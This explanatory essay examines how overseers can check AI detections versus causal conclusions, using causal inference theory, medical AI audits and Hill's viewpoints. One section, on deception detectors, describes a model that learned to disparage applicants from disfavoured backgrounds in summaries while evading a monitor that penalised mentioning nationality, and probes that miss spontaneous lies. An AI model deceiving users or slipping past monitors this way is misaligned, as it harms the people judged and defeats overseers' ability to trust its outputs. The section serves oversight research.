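# Should overseers trust AI causal conclusions less than AI detections?

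## What a causal conclusion adds to a detection

People use AI systems to analyze medical records, server logs, satellite images and genomes, and must then decide what to do with the outputs. These outputs contain two kinds of claim. A *detection* is a claim that a pattern, object, event or association is present in the data, such as "this scan contains a nodule." An *association* means that two things occur together more or less often than they would by chance. A *causal conclusion* is a claim that changing one thing would change another, or that one thing produced another, such as "the nodule is causing the cough." The *overseer* is the person who must accept, reject or act on these claims. The *standard of trust* is how much evidence the overseer requires before acting, beyond the output itself. The question is whether that standard should be higher for causal conclusions than for detections.

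One discovery shows how much a detection can differ from a causal conclusion. On September 23, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that agents running its model Claude had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. (An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own.) Anthropic's scientists had asked the agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions without human input, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, and produced 19 reports for people to review. One agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noticed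 a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and checked the literature and known systems for anything similar.

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene next to it, and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system used in modern gene editing. In CRISPR, the array stores the guides that direct an enzyme to its target.

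The findings up to this point are detections, since the repeats are in the sequence and anyone who has it can count them. There is much less evidence about what ART does. Anthropic's scientists found that the array gives rise to a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin reports that, in published data on one *Staphylococcus* phage, these reach up to 8% of all the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The team had not yet shown that the enzyme does anything, or that it acts on these RNAs. In their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write only that the findings suggest an enzyme system directed by the RNAs. "Directed" is a causal word because it implies that a different RNA would make the enzyme do something different, which had not yet been shown. Anthropic's page, last modified on October 28, 2026,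 still described the function as unknown.

Outside scientists made much the same distinction. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results do not "provide a mechanistic picture of exactly what's happening", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). In a post quoted in James O'Donnell's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (MIT Technology Review, 2026), a biologist wrote that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part.

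There is also a dispute about credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had kept drafts of a University of Copenhagen dissertation on a private Claude account, told CNN that this unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". Mestre does not allege deliberate copying, Recul notes, but thinks that prior knowledge and human direction contributed more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. His objection concerns Anthropic's account of what produced the discovery and doesn't affect the detection, since the repeats are there whoever saw them first. Anthropic's account is a causal conclusion, and it is difficult to check because it depends on whether the agents would have found the pattern without that knowledge and direction.

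### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted such questions into three levels, and *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gave the scheme a full mathematical treatment. The lowest level is association, or seeing, which covers questions such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. The second is intervention, or doing, which means setting a factor to a chosen value instead of observing the value it happens to have. For example, I might ask whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. The highest level is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened to the same case had the supposed cause been different. For example, once my headache has gone, I might ask whether the aspirin was the cause.

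Detections sit at the lowest level, as does much of what people admire in machine learning. Sorting pictures into cats and dogs, for example, requires only matching certain pixels with certain labels. A causal conclusion of the form "changing this would change that" sits at the second level, and one of the form "this produced that" usually sits at the third. The scheme is now commonly used to evaluate AI systems too. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses it to organize its tests.

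Two pieces of notation express the difference between the lower levels. P(Y given X) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happens to be true. P(Y given do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone made X true in every case, regardless of what would otherwise have decided it. Bareinboim and colleagues define both using a structural causal model, which is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables in the list and from background factors outside it. To find P(Y given X), one runs all the rules and looks only at the cases in which X came out true. To find P(Y given do(X)), one replaces the rule for X with a fixed value, leaves every other rule alone, and runs the model again.

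In their simplest example, someone throws two dice and records the sum and the difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be zero, and P(difference 0 given sum 2) is 1. Now suppose the person records the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. The difference will still be zero in one throw out of six, so P(difference 0 given do(sum 2)) is 1/6. Changing the recorded sum has no effect on the difference, even though a correctly recorded 2 is perfect evidence that the difference is zero.

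A 2019 review on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*, expresses doubt that the do-operator "makes sense as a general construct". It also points out that Pearl's diagrams show whether one thing causes another, while much of statistics is about the size of the effect. The doubt about the do-operator is strongest when nobody can say what it would mean to set the factor, as with a person's age. A drug is an easier case, because a doctor either prescribes it or does not.

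### A drug that does nothing

Suppose that an AI system goes through the records of 1,000 hospital patients, half of whom took a certain drug. It reports that 30% of the patients on the drug had a bad outcome, compared with 15% of the rest. Doctors gave the drug mainly to people who were already very ill, as often happens, so 80% of the patients on it were severe cases, compared with 20% of the others. Severe cases have a bad outcome 35% of the time and mild cases 10% of the time, with or without the drug.

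| | On the drug | Not on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 400 patients, 140 bad outcomes (35%) | 100 patients, 35 bad outcomes (35%) |
| Mild cases | 100 patients, 10 bad outcomes (10%) | 400 patients, 40 bad outcomes (10%) |
| All patients | 500 patients, 150 bad outcomes (30%) | 500 patients, 75 bad outcomes (15%) |

The detection is true. Patients on the drug do fare badly twice as often, and an overseer who recounts the records will get the same two percentages. But comparing patients within either row of severity shows that the drug does nothing. The whole gap in the bottom row exists because sicker patients were more likely to get the drug. Severity is a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause (taking the drug) and the supposed effect (the bad outcome).

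What would happen if the hospital gave the drug to everyone? Of the 1,000 patients, 500 are severe cases, of whom 175 would have a bad outcome, and 500 are mild cases, of whom 50 would. That makes 225, or 22.5%. If the hospital withheld the drug from everyone, the figure would again be 22.5%. The two calculations for the drug differ only in their weights:

- P(outcome given drug) = 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%
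- P(outcome given do(drug)) = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 10% = 22.5%

The upper line uses the mix of severe and mild cases among the people who got the drug. The lower line uses the mix among all patients, because once everyone takes the drug, taking it is no longer related to how ill a person is.

The detection is still useful. A ward manager can use the drug as a marker of risk to decide which patients need closer watching, and the marker will work for as long as doctors keep prescribing as they do now. But a pharmacist who withdraws the drug will not halve the rate of bad outcomes.

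In other cases the mistake would do harm as well as waste effort. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. If a public health official gave the drug to everybody, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. A quarter of this population has a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps them but harms everyone else. The raw survival rates favor the drug because doctors mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people in this population have. The third level adds that the drug would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died and killed about 90% of the untreated patients who survived. The doctors had chosen well, but an official who treated everyone because of the raw survival rates would have caused many deaths.

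### Other routes to the same two percentages

Like confounding, *reverse causation* can make a true association misleading, because the supposed effect brings about the supposed cause. In the same report, 30% against 15%, the bad outcome might be a kidney failure that sets in weeks before anyone diagnoses it, and whose early symptoms lead doctors to prescribe the drug. The dates in the records would not reveal this, because the prescription comes before the diagnosis. Setting the drug by hand would again leave the overall rate at 22.5%, since a prescription cannot cause an illness that has already begun. Data can sometimes reveal the direction of causation. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) describes cases in which an extra source of randomness leaves evidence of the direction, though an unobserved common cause can be another possible explanation.

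A *selection effect* is an association created by how cases got into the data. Suppose that 1,000 people took the drug and 150 of them had a bad outcome, a rate of 15%, the same as among people who did not take it. Of the 850 who did well, 500 saw no need to return to the clinic, which dropped them from its records. The records now hold 500 people on the drug, 150 of them with a bad outcome, a rate of 30%. The AI has counted correctly, and there is no confounder to adjust for. The rate is higher only because patients are missing, and analyzing the remaining records more carefully would not recover their data.

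The same table could also describe a harmful drug. Suppose that doctors had in effect assigned the drug at random and graded severity only a month later, and that the drug itself turns mild cases into severe ones, which is why 80% of the patients on it are severe. Giving the drug to everyone would then produce a bad outcome in 30% of patients, and withholding it would lower the rate to 15%. Adjusting for severity, which was right in the original story, would now hide the harm the drug does. Whether the drug is harmless or doubles the risk depends on whether severity came before or after the drug, which can't be determined from the counts in the table.

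### What watching can and cannot settle

This is an instance of a general result that Bareinboim and colleagues call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. They show that for any structural causal model, another model gives exactly the same probabilities for everything one could observe but different answers about what would happen under some intervention. Similarly, for almost all models, even complete knowledge of the effects of every intervention leaves some counterfactual questions open. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception.

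Observational data do not in general settle what would happen if someone acted. More data of the same kind do not help. Data from a million patients would make the two percentages more precise, but they would still fit the harmless drug and the harmful one equally well. More computing power does not help either, as Bareinboim and colleagues note, because the data lack the necessary information.

People also tend to forget that a treatment can have an effect even when the data show no association. Bareinboim and colleagues give a model in which half of treated patients and half of untreated patients recover, so a search for associations would find none. Yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to three quarters, while treating no one would leave it at one half. The factors that influence who gets treated happen to hide the benefit. "There is no association" is therefore a detection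 result, while "the treatment has no effect" is a causal conclusion. An overseer who would question a claim of harm has the same reason to question a claim of harmlessness.

Causal knowledge is still possible, a point made explicitly in the paper that proves the theorem. There are two main ways to get it. One is randomization. If a coin toss rather than a doctor decides who gets the drug, severe cases will fall about equally into both groups. In a large trial of the drug in the original example, both groups would come out near 22.5%, and the apparent harm would vanish. The other way is to bring in causal assumptions from outside the data. Someone who knows that doctors graded severity before prescribing, and is prepared to assume that nothing else influences both the prescription and the outcome, can compare patients of similar severity, reweight the rows of the table, and arrive at 22.5%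 without a trial.

Such assumptions are normal in causal inference. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define the field as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and note that it requires assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. Bareinboim (2025) describes the process as an engine that takes in a causal question, some data, and a model encoding the investigator's assumptions, and outputs a verdict on whether the assumptions and data together suffice to answer the question. The verdict depends on the assumptions being right, and investigators often cannot test those assumptions with the data they have. When epidemiologists cannot run experiments, they have long argued from both data and background knowledge, often using nine viewpoints that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed in 1965.

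Conclusions about single cases require still more. If a trial finds the same rate, 22.5%, in both groups, the result is equally consistent with a drug that does nothing to anybody and a drug that harms some patients and saves the same number of others. A pharmacist could conclude from the trial that withdrawing the drug will not change the overall rate, but a grieving family could not learn from it whether the drug caused their relative's death. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on a University of California, Los Angeles website, states that computing expressions at the third level requires a model of the underlying functions, or at least knowledge of some of their properties. Scientists sometimes have such a model. Bareinboim and colleagues mention molecular biology and Newtonian physics as fields where it may be feasible to work out the mechanism itself and then read off the causal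 answers. Biologists would like to reach roughly that position with ART.

The theorem applies to human and AI reasoners alike because it concerns what a body of data contains. Given only the hospital's table, neither an experienced epidemiologist nor a language model can tell the harmless drug from the harmful one. An AI system could get the missing information in the same ways a person could. It may have read the reports of earlier trials or the hospital's protocol for grading severity, and an AI agent with access to a laboratory may be able to run the experiment.

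So the theorem gives no reason to trust an AI's causal conclusion less than a human's from the same evidence, but it does give a reason to ask either of them where the causal information came from. As the philosopher Nancy Cartwright puts it, "no causes in, no causes out". Every causal conclusion from observational data depends on at least one premise that the data did not supply, such as "severity came before the drug" or "nobody dropped out of the records", and an overseer can ask for that premise and try to check it. A detection also depends on premises about whether the data are sound, such as that the scanner works and the records are accurate. A causal conclusion needs those premises in addition to its causal ones.

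### Three candidate answers

The mathematics is clearer than what an overseer should do about it. On one view, the extra premise justifies a stricter standard for all causal conclusions. The AI's report of 30% against 15% might then pass after a recount, while "the drug doubles the risk" would always have to wait for further evidence. Another view is that all outputs should meet the same standard, because an AI can misread a scan as easily as it can mistake a confounder for a cause, and checking detections less strictly could lead to errors too. A third view is that the standard should depend on the evidence for the particular claim and on what the overseer plans to do with it. The ward manager could then use the association as it stands, but the pharmacist could not, and a causal conclusion from a large randomized trial might deserve more trust than a detection from a blurred scan.

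## How to check an AI detection

An overseer can check a detection by looking for the thing the AI reported, for example by opening the record and studying the scan or counting the repeats. When a system reads thousands of records a day, overseers can't check every output, so they check a sample and infer from it how far to trust the rest. The procedure is the same whether the AI detects tumors, network intruders, or overstated causal wording in scientific abstracts.

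### The audit

The overseer first defines what counts as a true case. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran one model on 198,494 hospital visits to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They scored the same predictions against three established definitions, under which sepsis occurred in 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of visits. The model's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

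The definition also needs a unit of counting and a time window. A newer version of a widely used sepsis model scores each patient every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that 13% to 26% of its flags were correct, depending on the hospital system, when they counted whole hospital visits. The figure was 2% to 4% when they counted single scores and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours.

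The time window matters as much in cancer screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammogram reader on 115,973 women in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The AI caught 91% of the cancers that the original screening had found, but that count leaves out cancers the human readers missed. When the team added cancers found over the next 39 months, the AI caught 54% and the first human reader caught 44%.

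Next, the overseer draws one random sample from the flagged items and another from the unflagged ones. Checking only flagged items would show how many are false alarms but not how many cases the detector missed.

People then label both samples without seeing the AI's verdict, because a labeler who knows the AI flagged an image may look harder for a reason to agree. The verdict can also influence the labels indirectly. One standard definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so if an alarm prompts a doctor to order both, those orders help confirm the alarm. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the scores from hospital staff, but staff at the hospitals Wong and colleagues studied received the alarms.

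Finally, the overseer computes three numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the detector flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The third is the share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 records are true cases, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
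|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Non-cases | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All records | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, are correct. Non-cases outnumber true cases 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate produces far more false flags than true ones. If 1,000 of the records were true cases, the same detector would produce 900 true flags and 450 false ones, so 67% of its flags would be correct. If only 10 were true cases, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. A hospital therefore can't rely on the share of correct flags measured at another hospital where the disease is more common, even if the detector works equally well in both.

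### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an overseer checks 300 randomly drawn items and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and any higher error rate would make it even less likely. The overseer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of items. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

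This result is weaker than it looks when targets are rare. In the example above, a program that never flagged anything would be wrong on only 1% of the records. If there were 10 true cases instead of 100, a check of 300 random records would find no errors in that program's output about three times in four.

Sampling flagged and unflagged items separately helps, but missed cases remain hard to find. The 9,415 unflagged records contain 10 missed cases, and a sample of 300 will probably include none of them. Finding none would show only that missed cases make up less than about 1% of the unflagged records, so there could still be as many as 94. With 94 misses, the detector's sensitivity would be 49% rather than 90%. The overseer can label many more unflagged records or, in some fields, wait until the missed cases become apparent.

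### A sepsis alarm at a new hospital

An audit supports trust only under the conditions it tested. Epic, an American medical-records software company, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. University of Michigan researchers tested it on 27,697 of their own patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reported that the model ranked patients correctly by risk 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet. Jercich wrote in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

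The Michigan team had left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. This mattered because the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who has just prescribed antibiotics already suspects an infection and gains little from an alarm that the prescription helped set off. Wong and colleagues list this input among the likely reasons for the poor results, along with unsuitable labels and limited generalization.

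The second version of Epic's sepsis model lets each hospital system tune it on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models generally did worse, and varied more, in outside tests than in the company's own. An Epic spokesperson replied, in a statement that Vaidya reported, that most of those tests covered first-generation models. The spokesperson added that Epic advises customers to validate its tools locally, which its critics also recommend.

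Conditions also change over time. Kelly and colleagues set the threshold for Google's mammogram reader using images from about 2016, then ran it silently at two London screening services in 2023. It would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked the images as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, but the old threshold did not suit the new images. After about two weeks the team adjusted it, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. An overseer who relied on the AUROC alone would not have noticed the problem.

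### Shortcuts

A detector can also do well in an audit by detecting something that accompanies its target instead of the target itself. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that an image classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

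Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain. The detector flags 76 of those 80 but only 8 of the 20 without one. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, but it finds only 40% of the untreated patients, who are the ones it most needs to find. An overseer who calculates sensitivity separately for the two groups will see this gap.

To do that, the overseer has to think of the drain as a possible shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other known shortcuts, including the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner, and surgeons' marks on the skin around a lesion. Some of these cues are invisible to people. AI can help find such cues. In the chest-drain study, the researchers picked out the 120 internal features that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without. They then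 asked a language model which of these looked like a tube or another cue that was not itself evidence of the disease.

The presence of a cue in the data doesn't show that the detector uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang on a model that reads tissue slides. The model's internal features predicted which hospital a slide came from with an AUROC of 0.948. Zhang filtered the features until that figure fell to 0.579, close to chance. The AUROC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the disease signal hardly depended on the hospital.

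Whether a detector relies on a shortcut is thus a causal question about the detector: would its output change if the drain were not in the picture? Such questions are much easier to answer than causal questions about patients, because an overseer can often edit the image, run the detector again, and compare the two outputs.

### A large success in breast screening

The best evidence that AI detections can deserve trust comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether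 one or two of them read it.

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. These are the missed cases that are hard to find in an ordinary audit. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that with AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers.

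The university describes the main result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It rules out an increase of 20% or more, which is what the researchers designed it to test. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

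Even in this cancer screening study, most recalls were false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives figures for the first 80,033 women. For every 1,000 women screened with AI, radiologists recalled 22 and found 6.1 cancers, so about 28% of recalls were correct. Without AI, about 26% were correct.

MASAI tested radiologists working with an AI system, so its results can't justify letting the AI work alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI systems reading without help and found an average AUROC of 0.89. But the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from 0.73 to 0.96. According to the review, only one randomized trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in cancer detection. The NHS has now begun a larger trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to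 The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

It took a randomized trial to get this far because the health service wanted to know both whether the AI's marks were accurate and what would happen to women if screening programs adopted the AI. The second question is causal.

### Detections that contain a causal conclusion

Some outputs look like detections but make a causal claim. For example, a monitor might report that an AI system "is deceiving its user". Several research groups are building such monitors, often as *probes*, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input.

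Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the labeled examples needed to test such detectors. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. A poker player who bluffs meets this definition, because the player would act differently if the opponent were likely to react differently. A stick insect also misleads predators, but it doesn't meet the definition because it would look like a stick whatever they believed. So labeling a case correctly requires knowing what the system would have done in other circumstances, which is a counterfactual question, on the highest level of Pearl's hierarchy.

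One of their examples is a model that summarizes loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides who gets the loan. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored backgrounds more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired the harsher wording without planning to. Both explanations fit the summaries, so two careful labelers could read them all and still disagree about which is right.

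Researchers often get around the shortage of examples by instructing a model to deceive, but the resulting detector may not work on other deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a probe that separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely recognized spontaneous deception, which arose without an instruction. For the larger of two models, only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers in the test were spontaneous. A probe that caught every instructed case and no spontaneous ones would therefore have 96% sensitivity but, like the chest-drain detector, would miss the cases an overseer most needs to know about.

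A probe's performance depends heavily on its training examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. They recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception an organization is worried about. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts, and also found that the training data affected how well a probe could separate its target from things that merely accompany it.

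An overseer can split such a report into a detection and a causal conclusion. "The system's written reasoning describes a plan to mislead the user" is a detection, and anyone with the transcript can check it. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models but doubt that the labels will always be enough. "The system misled the user because it wanted the loan approved" is a causal conclusion. Researchers can test it by changing what the model has been told, running it again, and seeing whether its behavior changes, an experiment that can't be run on a patient who has already died. This is slower than reading a transcript, and the result still needs interpretation.

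### Can a detector keep working when conditions change?

An overseer who re-audits a detector at every new site does not need to know why it works. To skip those audits, the overseer would need a detector that can adapt to differences between sites. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An "agent" in the paper is anything that chooses a decision to achieve a goal, including a classifier that decides whether to flag an image.

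An invented example shows how the proof works. Everyone in ward A has received a treatment that leaves 20% of patients ill, and everyone in ward B is ill. A detector has to guess whether a patient is ill, knowing only the probability that the patient comes from ward A. The better guess is "ill" when that probability is low and switches to "well" at 62.5%, because 0.625 × 20% + 0.375 × 100% = 50%. An observer who sees a detector that always makes the better guess switch at 62.5% can work backwards to the effect of the intervention, which is that the treatment leaves 20% of patients ill, from the guesses alone. Richens and Everitt show that enough mixtures of this kind reveal every causal relation that affects the agent's success.

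The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent must do well under every *local intervention* on every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as setting it to a fixed value.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- At least some changes in the environment must alter the best decision.
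- The agent's decision must not affect the things on which its success depends. This is true of a program that only labels X-rays, but not of a sepsis alarm that leads to treatment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version without this restriction.

The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions only where the probabilities happen to balance exactly. If the agent performs slightly worse than optimally, an observer can still recover an approximate causal model, though it may omit weak causal links.

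No detector described above comes close to meeting the first assumption, since both the sepsis model and the mammogram reader needed new thresholds in new settings. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to have less causal knowledge, but still some. Their theorem also doesn't cover some common changes, such as new selection effects in how cases enter the data. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* objects to the phrase "world model" in their title because the proof shows that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent contains such a model or uses it to make decisions.

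Good performance on many tasks in one environment is weaker evidence of causal knowledge than good performance when the environment changes. *General agents contain world models* (2025) concludes that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than taking on new tasks in the same one. A system that can find many diseases in one hospital's scans may therefore still fail on scans from another hospital.

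A developer who promises that a detector will work anywhere is making a claim about what would happen under interventions, so the overseer can ask where the developer got the causal information to support it. If the developer trained the detector only on old records, those records alone usually won't have provided that information. A hospital doesn't need to rely on the promise if it audits the detector on its own patients and repeats the audit when it buys new scanners.

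## Judging an AI's causal conclusion by Hill's nine viewpoints

Austin Bradford Hill presented his nine viewpoints in London on January 14, 1965, at the first meeting of the Royal Society of Medicine's Section of Occupational Medicine, of which he was president. One of the section's aims was to spread information about hazards at work, especially rare ones. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) begins by asking how anyone recognizes such a hazard in the first place. Doctors sometimes know in advance that a chemical is poisonous, but more often they have only an association, for example between dust in the air and a respiratory illness. Hill asked in what circumstances they could pass from the association "to a verdict of causation".

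Hill set aside what philosophers mean by a cause and said that the decisive question for people who want to prevent disease is whether changing the environment would make the illness more or less frequent. This is a question about intervention, the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. A hospital faces the same question when an AI system reports that a drug doubles the risk of a bad outcome.

Hill assumed that the association was clear-cut and too large to attribute to chance, so an overseer should check the detection before turning to his list. The nine viewpoints are aspects of an association to consider before deciding that causation is the likeliest explanation. They were meant to help people decide whether "there is any other way" to explain the facts, but Hill thought that none was essential and none could provide "indisputable evidence for or against" a cause. He added that in practice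 some actions call for more evidence than others. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* notes that Hill's lecture became famous as a checklist, which he did not claim to be writing. Researchers still use the list. *GLP-1 and dual GIP/GLP-1 receptor agonists’ psychopharmacology and putative neuropsychiatric associated effects* applies it to a family of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, and describes such evaluations as "narrative and interpretative".

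### Strength

Hill put strength first because a strong association is harder to explain away. In the 18th century, Percivall Pott compared the occupations of patients with scrotal cancer with those of other patients and correctly concluded that chimney sweeping was a cause. Even in the 1910s, sweeps died of this cancer at about 200 times the rate of workers with no special exposure to tar or mineral oil.

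Hill noted that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, but of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate. He thought there was good evidence that smoking caused both, but he could easily imagine diet or lack of exercise explaining the smaller difference. He argued that anything else that explained the larger one would have to be so closely linked to smoking that investigators should have noticed it.

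Statisticians have since quantified this argument. Suppose exposed people have R times the risk of everyone else, and one hidden confounder explains the whole difference. If the confounder is as strongly associated with the exposure as with the disease, each association must be a risk ratio of at least R + √(R × (R − 1)), called the *E-value*. If one association is weaker than that, the other must be stronger. The E-value is 17.5 for a ninefold risk and 3.4 for a doubled risk.

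An overseer should therefore ask an AI system for the ratio and the rates behind it, since "significantly associated" could describe either case. The calculation is easy, and *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) presents case studies of language models assisting with such analysis. It is harder to know whether a strong enough confounder exists. In *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) asked models to identify confounders in the Coronary Drug Project, for which experts had published lists. The models chose the experts' confounders only slightly more often than the variables experts had rejected, even though text about those lists was in their training data. Newer models may do better, but an overseer should still ask someone who knows the hospital or the factory about possible confounders.

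A weak association can also be causal. Hill's example was the meningococcus, a bacterium that causes meningitis in relatively few of the people who carry it.

### Consistency and specificity

Consistency means that different people have found the same association in different places, at different times and by different methods. By 1964, researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in 29 studies that looked back at patients' histories and 7 that followed people over time. Hill gave weight to the variety of methods because the same error was unlikely to affect all of them.

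Hill gave much less weight to exact repetition of a study than to similar results reached in different ways. Suppose that researchers ask patients awaiting surgery for a peptic ulcer about recent crises at home, and compare their answers with those of patients awaiting a hernia operation. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to the hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia repair. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises do not cause ulcers, and repeating the survey elsewhere will give the same misleading result. When an AI reports that several analyses agree, the overseer should ask whether they used different patients and methods or the same records each time.

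Sometimes nobody can repeat the observation. Hill described a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with a fraction of one. Deaths from causes other than cancer were close to the expected number, and the extra cancers occurred only among men who worked in the chemical processes. This is *specificity*, an association that holds for particular people and particular diseases and not for others. Hill considered it a strong argument when present, but he warned against demanding it, because one cause can produce several diseases. Contaminated milk, for example, spread scarlet fever, tuberculosis and typhoid.

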